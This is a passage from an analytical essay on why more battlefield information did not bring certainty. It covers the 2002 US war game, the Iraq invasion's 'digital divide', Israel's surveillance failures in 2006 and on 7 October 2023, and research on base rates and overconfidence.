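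Van Riper did not object to starting again. According to OODA Loop, he had played in enough war games to expect a reset, and his team got ready for another round. The dispute was over how the exercise was run after the restart. From 29 July the exercise director sent orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. The referees forbade Red to shoot at Blue's transport aircraft, told it to leave air defences in the open where Blue could destroy them, and refused to let it use chemical weapons. Van Riper gave up command six days into the exercise and stayed on as an adviser.

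Some of the scripting hid failures that the exercise was supposed to reveal. Blue could not find Van Riper's character with its own simulated sensors, so from 5 August the controllers gave Blue his location every day until his scheduled death on 9 August. When Blue could not gather enough troops to storm four islands, the controllers told Red to surrender two of them. Bell praised the plan for a raid on a terrorist group as proof that the net assessment worked, but the plan's information had come directly from the controllers, and planners later worked backwards to connect it to the database. Blue also fired 67 more missile interceptors than would have existed in 2007, even if the first batch had arrived a year early.

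Kernan denied that anyone had decided the results in advance. He said Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise. Troops fight in an exercise to show how well they perform, whereas the organisers of an experiment may interfere to make sure every idea gets a trial, for example by forcing a commander into a risky raid to see how fast his staff can plan it. Zenko, who interviewed most of the senior people involved, thinks popular accounts rely too much on Van Riper and that much of what went wrong was inevitable given what Congress had demanded. In Jones's *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, Zenko also defends refloating the ships as necessary to keep such a complicated game going.

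Even so, the command admitted in its final report that the controllers had restricted Red until "the end state was scripted", and that this guaranteed a Blue victory. Kernan's distinction justifies refloating the ships and scripting a raid to test how fast a staff can plan, but it does not justify counting a scripted success as evidence that Blue could find or outwit an enemy. Some officials did something close to this when they told the press that the exercise had validated every major concept.

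By September Kernan was more cautious. He recommended buying a flying command post, which had cost about $500,000 to develop and had kept Bell in contact from the air with over 400 planners and commanders. He also wanted the shared online workspace adopted immediately. But he said the net assessment still lacked the tools it needed, and effects-based operations, the planning method that depended on it, "ain't ready yet". Bell called the exercise a "eureka" moment and later set up at least 20 teams in other commands to play the enemy.

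### A bridge over the Euphrates

The invasion of Iraq began eight months after the fleet sank. McMaster and others have credited the new technology with much of the success, but the largest Iraqi counterattack of the war surprised the battalion it hit.

The battle was for a bridge, which the Americans called Objective Peach, about 30 kilometres southwest of Baghdad. HistoryNet reports that the Iraqi commander in the area, Raad al-Hamdani, called it Iraq's Remagen, after the German bridge that American troops captured in 1945 to cross the Rhine. Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone, whose tank battalion was assigned to take the bridge, told PBS that an army that held the river would keep the invaders out of Baghdad. The Iraqis had rigged the bridge with explosives and damaged half of it, but Marcone's men crossed the river under a smoke screen on 2 April.

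MIT Technology Review's *How Technology Failed in Iraq* (2004) reports that Marcone had about 1,000 soldiers, 30 tanks and 14 Bradley fighting vehicles on the far side that night, with his reinforcements stuck behind him. He had learned from an intercepted message that one Iraqi brigade was coming from the airport, but at three in the morning three brigades arrived from three directions, with 25 to 30 tanks, 70 to 80 armoured carriers and between 5,000 and 10,000 men. "We got nothing until they slammed into us," Marcone said.

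Marcone thought the Iraqis had made no special effort to hide. Hundreds of airborne and satellite sensors were watching the country for columns like this one, the kind of force Libicki had expected sensors to follow. Marcone acknowledged that somebody above him may have known about it, in which case the sensors had worked but the information never reached him at the bridge.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, headquarters in Qatar and Kuwait had 42 times the bandwidth of their predecessors in 1991, and sometimes received so much data that they had to stop accepting it. Passing it on to the front depended on microwave relays that worked only when they stood still and had a clear line to the next one, and the columns were moving too fast for this. One brigade intelligence officer told the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that studied the campaign, that his unit had to stop every few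 hours, raise an antenna and try to download what it could, and that its computers then froze for 10 to 12 hours at a time. In three cases Iraqis attacked vehicles that had stopped to receive data on enemy positions, and some crews switched the system off.

RAND's Walter Perry called the result a "digital divide" because division headquarters and above had a good enough view, while commanders at the front all said theirs was terrible. The Marines on the other route to Baghdad reported finding the enemy "by running into them". At Objective Peach the Americans won easily because of their training, firepower, better equipment and air support, and because the Iraqis were incompetent. Owen Cote of MIT warned that a stronger opponent might have exploited such surprises.

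### What worked in Iraq and Afghanistan

Blue Force Tracker was the best part of the network and one of the simplest. At least 2,500 vehicles carried a device that broadcast an identification code and the vehicle's satellite-derived position. These data were so compact that they still got through by satellite when everything else had failed. Planners had meant the system's short text messages as a backup, but they became the main way for units that had moved beyond radio range to receive orders.

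Friendly vehicles are much easier to track than enemy ones because they report their own positions. The tracker removed uncertainty about one's own side, which is a large part of the fog of war, but it could not have shown Marcone the three enemy brigades.

Precision strikes also improved. During the sandstorm of late March 2003, a radar aircraft detected a Republican Guard unit manoeuvring near American troops, and bombers attacked it with satellite-guided bombs that did not need clear air. More than half of the air sorties in the war took off without an assigned target and received one in flight. Cebrowski took this as proof that networks worked, because many of the targets would have vanished during the hours that planning used to take.

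John Arquilla of the Naval Postgraduate School thought the network had failed the ground troops because the Army passed information up to headquarters and orders back down. He contrasted this with Afghanistan in late 2001, where small special forces teams shared information directly with one another. One night a pilot saw lights flashing in the mountains and radioed the man who ran the teams' secure web page. A nearby team went to look, found trucks carrying Taliban fighters and called for a bomber. A Navy aircraft hit both ends of the convoy within minutes, and a gunship destroyed the rest.

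This is a good example of what networks can do, but soldiers on the ground had identified the trucks. The same lights could have come from refugees, like the column the radar found in Kosovo. The example is also one supporter's account of one success, while the complaints from Iraq came from many units.

### Information instead of armour

Meanwhile, the Army was pursuing a much larger program based on the same technology. Future Combat Systems was a plan to join new vehicles, drones and ground robots through a single network, and the Army hoped to finish the program by 2014. In 2004 it expected the program to cost more than $100 billion and require at least 31 million lines of code. The software was supposed to process sensor data, tell friend from foe, choose targets and guide decisions.

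The vehicles could be light because, in the words of the Army's slogan, their crews would see, understand and act first. A tank needs thick armour because an enemy may shoot before its crew has noticed him. If the crew knew where he was, it could fire from beyond his range or take another road, and it would need much less protection. The Army could then largely replace its 64-ton tanks, which took weeks to move by ship, with vehicles light enough to fly to a war. Cebrowski added that heavy tanks burn so much fuel that they need long supply convoys, which the enemy can attack instead of the tanks.

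McMaster had warned about such a force losing its network, and Stuart Johnson, Libicki's co-editor, said it would be left with "small, less capable battle platforms". The fighting at Objective Peach was a rough test of this. Marcone's battalion lost the network and survived a surprise attack partly because it had heavy tanks. A lighter unit might have done as well with enough air support, but the new force's designers couldn't count on that.

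The occupation of Iraq then exposed American forces to hidden roadside bombs, which seeing the enemy first did little to stop. By late 2004 these bombs were one of the main causes of American deaths. A crew that knew the position of every enemy tank could still drive over a buried bomb. Finding the people who planted the bombs usually took tips from local residents, as Libicki had predicted for fighters who look like civilians.

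Secretary of Defense Robert Gates ended the programme in 2009. He objected that its vehicles relied on information to make up for thin armour, despite the lessons of close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2012, RAND attributed the failure to requirements that the Army had set before it knew whether the technology could meet them. The programme therefore had problems with both its engineering and its theory of war, and better software would have fixed only the engineering.

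### The end of effects-based operations

Effects-based operations, which Kernan had declared unready in 2002, went beyond locating the enemy. Planners were to choose each action based on the chain of consequences it would set off, including diplomatic and economic ones. For example, bombing a power station might switch off an air-defence radar and let transport aircraft through, but it might also cut power to a hospital and turn the public against the attackers. A planner who could calculate the whole chain could pick the action with the best result.

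Van Riper's report includes a case in which such a calculation went wrong. On the night of 30 July, Blue wanted to send transport aircraft along a route it thought Red's missiles still threatened. The Pentagon has blacked out what Blue did about the missiles, but one result was that civilians died because they could not get medical care. Red used this as propaganda, and Blue responded by moving its surveillance away at a critical time. Blue's earlier attacks had already destroyed the missiles, but its damage assessment missed this, so the planners based their predictions on wrong information.

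In August 2008 General James Mattis, the Marine who headed Joint Forces Command, told the command to stop using effects-based operations and the net assessment in its training and doctrine. He argued that they assumed war was far more predictable than it is, required knowledge of the enemy that nobody could get, and encouraged headquarters to control too much. He accepted that parts of the method were useful for choosing targets, where analysts can measure the results.

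Several Air Force officers defended the idea, replying that planners had used it successfully in the Gulf War air campaign. They said Joint Forces Command had taken the sensible habit of asking what an attack is meant to achieve and buried it under databases and jargon. Their argument is fair but limited, and Mattis partly accepted it by making an exception for targeting. The two sides disagree about how far along the chain of effects anyone can predict.

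The evidence from Kosovo is mixed. Haun believes that Slobodan Milosevic, the Yugoslav president, gave in partly because further bombing threatened Serbia's economy and his hold on power, the kind of effect the planners wanted. Russian diplomatic pressure also contributed. But NATO's leaders had authorised only three nights of strikes, and the first effect was the mass expulsion of the people they were trying to protect.

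## How were Israel's surveillance systems overcome in 2006 and 2023?

In 2006 Hezbollah, a Lebanese Shiite movement that Iran and Syria armed and trained, defeated Israeli surveillance by hiding. Its rockets were small, and its crews were in the open too briefly for aircraft to catch them. Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group that ruled Gaza, hid much less in 2023. Israeli soldiers watched its fighters rehearse an invasion, and Israeli intelligence had obtained the plan, but senior officers did not believe Hamas would carry it out. On 7 October its fighters knocked out the sensors along the border and broke through.

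### What Israel expected of air power

Israel withdrew from southern Lebanon in 2000, and some of its leaders concluded that the country would not have to fight another large war. The army cut its spending on reserve ground forces, and some tank crews patrolled Palestinian towns for years without training in their tanks. *We Were Caught Unprepared* (Matthews, 2008), a study for the US Army, describes how Israeli officers adopted the American idea of effects-based operations and came to believe that precise air strikes on an enemy's headquarters and communications could paralyse it with few or no ground troops.

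Dan Halutz, who in 2005 became the first air force officer to head the Israeli armed forces, had said that Israel should "part with the concept of a land battle". In April 2006 he signed a new 170-page doctrine. Ron Tira, an air force campaign planner, told Matthews that many experienced officers could not understand more than half of it. Orders under the doctrine might call for making the enemy feel "chased down", and commanders could not judge how well they were doing, as a pilot ordered to destroy a bridge can.

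The war began on 12 July 2006, when Hezbollah ambushed an Israeli border patrol and abducted two soldiers. Israel's border surveillance had detected the attackers. The night before, the electronic fence had registered contacts and another patrol had reported 20 Hezbollah fighters nearby. Five minutes before the ambush, an observation tower spotted a man with an anti-tank missile in the weeds. Neither warning seems to have reached the patrol. An elite Israeli unit had lain in wait at the same spot for days in late June, and the army had lowered the alert when nobody came.

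The army had two plans for such a crisis and meant to use them together. Aircraft would bomb Hezbollah for two or three days while the army called up reserves for an invasion as far as the Litani river. The government could then stop or order the invasion. Halutz rejected the invasion and proposed bombing alone. Strikes on Hezbollah's leaders and weapons, and on "symbolic" Lebanese targets, were supposed to make Hezbollah leave the south and disarm. The Israelis reportedly told Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, that they needed 35 days, half the time the bombing of Kosovo had taken.

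### How Hezbollah prepared

Hezbollah had spent six years preparing for this kind of war. Its leaders thought Israelis would not accept many casualties, so they expected bombing and planned to keep firing rockets through it. By 2006 they had 12,000 to 13,000 rockets. Many were Katyushas, short-range rockets that were inaccurate but could hit a town.

Firing a rocket took three small groups. After lookouts had checked the sky, the first group set up the launcher and left. The second brought the rocket and left, and the third prepared it for firing, often with a timer or a remote control. The whole sequence was supposed to take less than 28 seconds, and many crews travelled by bicycle. Even when a sensor located the launch correctly, an aircraft sent there could find the site empty.

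Matthews's account of the bunkers relies on articles by Alastair Crooke and Mark Perry, which describe nearly 600 stores of weapons and ammunition south of the Litani, with the most important bunkers as deep as 40 metres. Hezbollah built decoy bunkers where Israeli drones could see them and dug the real ones out of sight. Each unit knew of only three bunkers, so a prisoner could reveal little. Hezbollah had also turned some of Israel's agents, who reported important positions that did not exist. A drone picture and an agent's report might therefore confirm each other because Hezbollah had arranged both.

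Hezbollah's command system was underground too, but its ground fighters did not depend on it much. They worked in small cells that could fight without instructions, like the Red side in the American war game of 2002. Hezbollah kept tighter control of its rockets. Tira argues that Hezbollah had deliberately left Israel no vital centre to hit, and an effects-based plan needs one.

### What the bombing achieved

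On the first night the air force destroyed 54 launchers for Hezbollah's long-range Zelzal rockets, and Halutz told the prime minister, Ehud Olmert, "We've won the war." According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Years After the Israel-Hezbollah War*, Halutz had told the foreign minister that the war might be over within hours.

The strike on the launchers was a success for Israeli intelligence, but Hezbollah still hit Haifa on 16 July and killed eight people. Two days earlier, Israeli intelligence had correctly estimated that bombing and small raids would not cut the rocket fire below 100 rockets a day. Hezbollah fired 3,790 rockets in 34 days, about 111 a day, and killed 42 Israeli civilians. An American official guessed that the bombing had affected only 7 percent of Hezbollah's military resources.

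Israel also missed a whole type of weapon. An Iranian-made guided missile hit an Israeli warship and killed four of its crew. The crew had not switched on the ship's missile defences, and an Israeli admiral said the navy had not known that Hezbollah had such a missile.

The government's inquiry, the Winograd Commission (2008), praised the air force but found that some commanders and politicians had held "a baseless hope" that it could decide the war. The commission put more of the blame on the government's indecision and the army's failures on the ground. The government went to war without choosing between a short, hard blow, mainly from the air, and a large invasion, then went weeks without seriously discussing the choice. The army did not prepare for a large invasion until August, and its ground forces performed poorly when they finally attacked in strength, just before the ceasefire. In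 one valley, where infantry had reported the heights secure, anti-tank missiles hit 11 of 24 tanks.

CSIS's *Lessons of the 2006 Israeli-Hezbollah War* similarly concludes that Israel's tactics did not serve a plausible grand strategy. Matthews gives the doctrine more weight, but much of his evidence about it comes from Tira's emails, and he was writing for an army, which has its own reasons to doubt that aircraft can replace ground troops. The commission's explanation seems stronger. Knowing the location of every launcher would have made the bombing more effective, but the government would still have had to decide which of the two wars to fight.

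The one result the effects-based planners can point to is that the bombing changed the mind of Hassan Nasrallah, Hezbollah's leader, though too late to stop the rockets. He admitted afterwards that abducting the soldiers had been a terrible mistake.

### The barrier around Gaza

Israel withdrew from Gaza in 2005, and Hamas took control there in 2007. Israel then worried about tunnels as well as rockets, and in December 2021 it completed a new barrier along the border. World Israel News' *Israel completes anti-tunnel border wall with Gaza* (2021) reports that it was 65 kilometres long and cost 3.5 billion shekels ($1.1 billion). The barrier had an underground concrete wall with sensors to detect digging, and a "smart fence" above it more than six metres high, with hundreds of cameras, radars, control rooms and remotely controlled weapons. The defence minister, Benny Gantz, said it put an "iron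 wall" between Hamas and the people of southern Israel, according to *Israel completes ‘iron wall’ underground Gaza barrier* (2021).

The guns were supposed to reduce the number of soldiers needed at the border, as Hanauer and Connell (2024) note in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, a study for an American defence research institute. The army did have few soldiers there. In October 2022 it increased its force in the West Bank, the larger Palestinian territory, from 13 battalions to 26 because violence between Palestinians and Israeli settlers was rising. Two days before the attack it moved about 100 commandos there from the Gaza border. By 7 October it had 35 battalions in the West Bank and three at Gaza, or 32 and two according to Jones and Pinfold (2025) in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*. Each battalion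 at Gaza therefore had between 22 and 33 kilometres of border to cover.

### The morning of 7 October

Hamas began discussing a large attack after its 2014 war with Israel, and Yahya Sinwar developed the plan after becoming its leader in Gaza in 2017, according to the German broadcaster DW. Hamas knew that Israel was listening to its phones, and Jones and Pinfold think it probably used them to say what the eavesdroppers expected to hear. Hamas also benefited from a period of calm, when thousands of Gazans were working in Israel. An Israeli army spokesman later said the army had believed that their wages would keep the peace.

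According to Israel365 News's summary of the army's inquiry, Hamas considered attacking on two Jewish holidays in September before choosing a third, on Saturday 7 October. Hamas commanders began preparing their forces at about 11 p.m. the night before and finished briefing them by 4 a.m. The first wave crossed into Israel at 6:29 a.m.

Hamas's written plan called for drones to knock out security cameras and communications equipment before the ground assault, and Hanauer and Connell say the attack followed it almost exactly. Hamas had accurate information about the sensors and immediately destroyed them or cut their power. This made the remotely controlled guns a weak substitute for soldiers, because a gunner in a control room needs a working camera and communications link.

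Hamas then broke through the fence in at least 60 places, nearly one for every kilometre. Its fighters attacked the nearby bases and killed many of the young women conscripts who watched the border cameras. In all, thousands of attackers killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

The army's Gaza Division "was effectively defeated for several hours", in the words of the military inquiry quoted by JNS, an Israeli news agency. Senior headquarters did not realise this at the time. The division's silence could have meant that it was busy, that its radios were down or that the enemy had overrun it, and the generals had no quick way to find out which. The air force responded quickly, but its crews had great difficulty telling soldiers, civilians and attackers apart, according to the BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians*.

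### What Israeli intelligence knew

Even if every sensor had worked, the fence would have given only a few minutes' warning. Earlier warning had to come from intelligence, and Israel had plenty of it.

Israel had heard of a Hamas invasion plan as early as 2018, according to Michigan Public's (2025) report on an inquiry by Shin Bet, the domestic security service. More than a year before the attack, the army obtained a 40-page version and code-named it "Jericho Wall". In July 2022 the Gaza Division's intelligence officer presented the plan to senior officers as the gravest threat facing the troops defending the border. Other officers thought Hamas could not carry it out. Herzi Halevi, the army's chief of staff on 7 October, first heard of the plan two weeks into the war, JNS reports.

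The women at the cameras then saw Hamas rehearse parts of the plan. In the weeks before the attack they reported that its elite force was training almost daily, using replicas of Israeli villages, observation posts and a tank, and the drills were becoming more intense. In July 2023 a sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, reported that several elite battalions were training twice a week. "This is a plan designed to start a war," she wrote. A senior officer called the scenario "completely imaginary" and said that analysts had to separate posing from what was realistic.

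He had a point, because armed groups do train for show. But Israeli intelligence could have worked out which signs would distinguish training for show from preparation for an attack, such as drills that matched the captured plan step by step. Nobody ordered analysts to look for them. The KGB had made the opposite mistake with its checklist in the 1980s, when it treated ordinary events as signs of war.

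Shin Bet also had a human source in Gaza who warned of an attack in the week after Yom Kippur, which fell in late September. Its managers expected to receive more intelligence if an attack really was near. But the lack of further warnings did not show that Gaza was calm, because Israel was no longer listening closely. Unit 8200 had stopped intercepting Hamas's walkie-talkies, which its officers considered a waste of effort. In 2021 it had also stopped covering Gaza at night and at weekends, although the captured plan said that the attack would come on a Jewish holiday or the sabbath.

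About six hours before the attack, Israel learned that several dozen Hamas members had activated Israeli SIM cards, which would give them better phone service inside Israel. Halevi discussed this by phone with other senior officers. Hamas had done the same before earlier exercises, so they decided to return to the matter later and left the border as it was.

Even if Israeli officers thought an exercise was 20 times more likely than an attack, raising the alert level for the night would have been worthwhile, because an attack on an unready border was far more than 20 times as bad as a false alarm. However, according to the army's report, as described by the BBC, the wish to protect valuable sources contributed to the failure to raise the alert level, presumably because a sudden alert might have revealed what Israel knew.

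### Did technology cause the surprise?

The army published its first inquiries in February 2025. According to PBS, their main finding was that the army had wrongly believed Hamas was more interested in governing Gaza than in fighting. It had also believed that an 11-day war in May 2021 had deterred Hamas. The Center for Israel Education (2025) also lists overreliance on technological surveillance among the findings.

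There is good evidence that technology was to blame. Israel had few informants in Gaza after 2005 and relied increasingly on interception. Two former senior officers told the Washington Post that the emphasis on technology had eroded Unit 8200's "culture of warning". The barrier also made it seem safe to station few troops on the border. Hanauer and Connell could not establish whether the army had assessed how vulnerable the sensors were or had a plan for operating without them.

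But the surveillance systems had picked up the preparations, and their operators had noticed. Officers dismissed the Shin Bet informant as readily as the intercepts, so they were not simply trusting machines over people. Israel had made a similar mistake in 1973, long before the smart fence, when military intelligence was convinced that Egypt would not attack until it had a stronger air force and explained away the signs of the coming invasion.

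Politics explains much of the rest of Israel's failure in 2023. Benjamin Netanyahu's government considered Iran and Hezbollah more dangerous than Hamas, and it allowed Qatar to send money to Gaza. Netanyahu reportedly told members of his party in 2019 that supporting Hamas would help prevent a Palestinian state, though he denies having had such a strategy. His coalition also depended on parties that wanted soldiers in the West Bank to protect settlers. Jones and Pinfold argue that these priorities constrained intelligence officers' assessments. On this account, an officer who warned of an invasion contradicted government policy as well as a colleague's analysis.

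The troop numbers fit both explanations. The government moved soldiers because of the West Bank, but the fence probably made the move look like an acceptable risk. More battalions might not have prevented every breach, but they would have made it harder for Hamas to overrun the division once the sensors failed. The misjudgment came mainly from what commanders and politicians believed about Hamas, and technology made its consequences worse.

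The army's inquiries may be biased towards some causes, since the army was investigating itself and could not judge the government. A panel led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, reviewed 25 of them and in November 2025 also concluded that a lack of information had not caused the surprise, Lappin reports. The panel judged five of the inquiries so poor that the army needed to redo them, according to Bob's *New IDF probe reveals failures in five Oct. 7 investigations*. Nobody had yet examined how the army handled Jericho Wall, so Halevi's successor, Eyal Zamir, appointed another team to do it. Israel still had no state commission of inquiry that could question the politicians.

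The best evidence that the technology could work comes from Lebanon, where Israel blew up thousands of Hezbollah's pagers and walkie-talkies in September 2024, after about ten years of preparation, and then killed Nasrallah and other leaders. Jones and Pinfold credit precise intelligence and think the attacks crippled Hezbollah. Much the same agencies had failed against Hamas less than a year earlier. They had given Hezbollah far more attention, but their task in Lebanon was also different, since finding a leader or sabotaging a supply chain doesn't require knowing when an enemy will decide to attack.

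## Why did more information not bring certainty?

More information usually reduced uncertainty, but much less than planners expected. One reason is that most of what a sensor examines is not a target, so even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. Opponents also changed what the sensors could see, officers had reasons to inflate the numbers they reported, and people often became more confident without becoming more accurate. Better equipment or training can overcome some of these problems, but not all.

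### Base rates and decoys

Suppose an area contains 1,000 objects that might be tanks, and 20 of them are. A computer flags 90 percent of the tanks and 5 percent of everything else. It finds 18 of the 20 tanks but also flags 49 of the other 980 objects, so only 27 percent of the objects flagged on the commander's screen are tanks.

The enemy then puts out 40 decoys that fool the computer as often as real tanks do, and hides 10 of its tanks completely.

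| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks flagged | 18 | 9 |
| Decoys flagged | 0 | 36 |
| Other objects flagged | 49 | 49 |
| Symbols on the screen | 67 | 94 |
| Share that are tanks | 27 percent | 10 percent |
| Tanks missed | 2 | 11 |

The screen now shows 40 percent more targets, while the computer finds half as many. The software works as it did before, so tests from before the war would not reveal the problem.

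People also tend to overlook base rates, such as the small share of tanks in this example. *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) describes volunteers who judged from short character sketches whether someone was an engineer or a lawyer. They gave nearly the same answers whether the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers or the reverse. A commander who makes the same mistake will hear "90 percent" and think nine symbols in ten are tanks.

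The best objection is that a second look solves most of this problem. Without decoys, the computer cuts the search from 1,000 objects to 67. If a second sensor with the same error rates but independent mistakes checks those 67, about 16 tanks and two or three other objects will pass both tests, so almost nine in ten of the remaining objects will be tanks. American officers did something similar in 1979 and 1980 when they checked false missile warnings against satellites and radars.

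Decoys make the second look less useful. If they fool both sensors equally well, only about 19 percent of the objects that pass both tests will be tanks. If the second sensor detects heat and the decoys are cold, the share rises to about two-thirds. Neither sensor will find the ten hidden tanks. Engineers can therefore do a lot about clutter, but they have to keep working on decoys, and they may need a different kind of source to find well-hidden tanks.

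### The cost of adapting

Watts found evidence of adaptation in two tests in which the American military flew large mock air battles over Nevada in the late 1970s. Advanced American fighters fought smaller F-5s, which stood in for Soviet-built MiG-21s and carried only guns and short-range missiles. An officer who analysed the results found that small advantages in equipment tended to disappear as the opposing pilots adapted. In one test, interactions between the people involved influenced the results five times as much as factors such as the number of aircraft on each side.

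But adapting takes effort and limits what the enemy can do. The ten hidden tanks in the example are not attacking anyone, and the enemy had to build and move 40 decoys. Libicki made this argument for the American plan of the 1990s. It is a good argument when the aim is to stop an invasion, but it was much weaker in Kosovo, where Serbian troops could go on expelling people without their tanks.

An enemy also needs time and some knowledge of the system to adapt. North Vietnamese drivers had years to learn how American sensors worked, and Hamas knew where the cameras on the Gaza border were. In 1991, Iraq's army had only a few weeks of bombing to learn from, and it lost about half its tanks and artillery before the ground attack.

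### When a measure becomes a target

If crews attack 100 trucks at night, see 30 burn and 20 drive away, and can't tell what happened to the other 50, an honest report would give a range of 30 to 80 destroyed. If headquarters ranks squadrons by trucks destroyed, crews have a reason to count the doubtful cases as kills, and the reported total will drift towards 80 even if nobody lies about what they saw. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The law is usually stated as a warning that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

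The truck claims and body counts in Vietnam fit this account, but much of the evidence that incentives caused the errors is testimony from people who were there. The hamlet scores are the best counterexample, because they stayed fairly informative although advisers had a reason to inflate them. Incentives probably distorted the truck claims more because pilots over Laos often saw nothing at all, while advisers answered specific questions, such as whether guerrillas were collecting taxes, about places they could visit.

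### From facts to interpretation

As the facts become clearer, disagreement may shift to what they mean. In *War's Coming Digital Fog*, a review of Owens's book *Lifting the Fog of War*, Schrage compares commanders to financial traders, who all have nearly perfect data but still disagree about whether to buy or sell. Schrage found that many of the most important disputes in Owens's own accounts of the Gulf War and Kosovo were about how to interpret excellent data.

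He also points to a disaster in April 1994, when two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board, even though a radar aircraft was watching the area. An experienced pilot misidentified the helicopters, their identification equipment apparently failed, and the radar crew had seldom trained as a team. Scott Snook, an Army officer who studied the accident, found no single cause.

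The Japanese attacks of December 1941 show how a correct fact can lead to a wrong conclusion. American commanders in the Philippines learned of the attack on Pearl Harbor nine or ten hours before Japanese aircraft struck the islands. According to Watts, who draws on Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study, they still did not expect an immediate air attack because they assumed, correctly, that Japan's large aircraft carriers were busy at Pearl Harbor. They also believed, wrongly, that Japanese fighters based on Formosa, now Taiwan, lacked the range to reach the Philippines.

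However, this example also counts against the idea that uncertainty simply moves from facts to interpretation, because knowing the real range of the Japanese fighter would have corrected the commanders' conclusion. The comparison with traders is imperfect too, because people sell shares for many reasons besides disagreeing about their value, such as needing cash. Facts do remove some uncertainty, but what remains is often about intentions and priorities, which more facts of the same kind may not settle.

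### Spending the time gained

Faster information could give commanders more time to think, but they often use the information to act sooner. Suppose a staff needs six hours to locate the enemy, leaving two hours to choose a plan. If new sensors cut the search to one hour, the commander could have seven hours to choose. But if the enemy has also become faster and will attack in three hours, the commander again has only two. Watts expected a more transparent battlefield to pressure people to make life-or-death decisions in less and less time.

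His best evidence that speed creates new uncertainty is the 100-hour ground campaign of 1991. By the fourth day the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, did not know where his leading units were. One corps stopped at 1.30 in the morning instead of advancing until eight, and failed to take a road junction that Schwarzkopf wanted. Key officers had slept little since the attack began.

Watts compares this with a historian's remark that Confederate soldiers in the American Civil War could stand almost anything for four days but would crack on the fifth. He concludes that human endurance had not changed in 130 years. The comparison is suggestive but rests on little evidence, and Watts accepts that armies can keep going for longer if their soldiers get enough sleep.

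Still, using the time to act may be the right choice. In both the German attack on France in 1940 and the campaign of 1991, it was as if the faster side made two chess moves for each one its opponent made. Its own knowledge of the battlefield was getting worse, but the enemy's was getting worse faster. When a mistake would be worse than a delay, a commander can instead use the time to check, as the nuclear warning officers did when they looked at other instruments.

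### Does information make people too confident?

In 1965 Stuart Oskamp, an American psychologist, gave 32 judges, including clinical psychologists and psychology students, the life story of a young man in four instalments. After each instalment they answered the same 25 questions about him, each with five possible answers, and said how sure they were. Between the first instalment and the last, their confidence rose from 33 to 53 percent, but their accuracy rose only from 26 to 28 percent, where random guessing would have scored 20 percent.

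Slovic described a similar experiment in a 1973 talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*. Eight expert handicappers, who predict horse races from past results, each chose the five facts they would most want from a list of 88, then the 10, 20 and 40 they would most want. They then ranked the horses in 40 past races, with the names removed, using each set of facts. *Additional information*, a chapter on decision-making, reports that they picked 17 percent of the winners with every set, compared with 10 percent for guessing. With five facts they expected to pick 19 percent, which was about right. With 40 facts they expected to pick more than 30 percent.

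Individually, three of the eight handicappers became less accurate with more information, two became more accurate and three stayed about the same. The extra information also seems to have made their judgments less consistent, since their two rankings of the same race differed more when they had more of it.

This experiment supports only cautious conclusions. The handicappers chose their best five facts first, so later facts were bound to be less useful. Eight people judging 40 races also make only 320 predictions at each level of information, so an improvement of a few percentage points could be lost in chance variation, though one as large as the rise in confidence could not easily be.

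Later researchers have mostly tested the same idea in other settings instead of repeating the original experiments:

- Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, report three studies, one of them with college football experts. In all three, confidence rose more than accuracy.
- Hall and colleagues (2007), in *The illusion of knowledge*, found that basketball fans who bet real money earned less if they knew the teams' names, though they still believed the names helped.
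- Klein and O'Brien (2018), in *People use less information than they think to make up their minds*, tested a related idea. A replication project in 2024 repeated their result successfully, although only 14 of the 26 studies in that project held up.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people over three years on 344 questions about world events. As information came in, confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate. Forecasters were overconfident by about 3 percentage points, and by only 1 if they were trained and worked in teams. An hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year.

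The two sets of results are compatible because the forecasters and the handicappers received different kinds of new information. News makes an outcome easier to predict as an election or a treaty deadline approaches, whereas the handicappers' fortieth fact probably added little to their first five. The forecasters also received feedback, which Oskamp's judges did not. In Laos, an analyst counting trucks was more like the forecasters, because he could check his counts. An analyst estimating whether Hanoi would give up was more like Oskamp's judges, and some of his information came from an enemy trying to mislead him.

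National security officials judge uncertainty poorly when they have to answer quickly. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports a survey of 1,894 officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO members and partner countries, who made 63,130 estimates of whether statements were true. The study measured calibration, or how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. Statements that the officials considered 90 percent likely were true 57 percent of the time, and those they considered 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. They were overconfident in both directions, but especially prone to believe false statements. Two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence.

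These were quick answers to a survey, mostly about facts such as NATO's share of military spending, so they don't show how officials judge a real crisis. The same article cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were, if anything, underconfident. Careful written analysis may therefore correct much of the bias, but a commander with only a few minutes to decide may have to rely on the kind of intuition the survey measured.

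### Watts's explanation of friction

Watts thinks better technology will change how friction appears but will not remove it. He uses "friction" broadly, to include the fog of war, and traces it to human limits, dispersed information and the way small events can have large effects.

Human limits include fatigue, fear and how much a person can take in. When four aircraft fight four others, the pilots have to work out who should attack whom while turning so hard that they feel several times their normal weight. Billy Sparks, a former combat pilot who analysed or ran three large tests, said he had never seen anyone do this perfectly.

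Watts's argument about dispersed information comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that central planners could never gather everything that millions of buyers and sellers know. Watts adds that some military information does not exist yet when a commander needs it. In February 1991 nobody could know whether the coalition had destroyed enough of Iraq's Republican Guard to stop it from threatening its neighbours. The answer became clear in October 1994, when surviving units moved towards Kuwait again. Satellite images could have shown how many tanks remained in 1991, but not what Saddam Hussein would do with them three years later.

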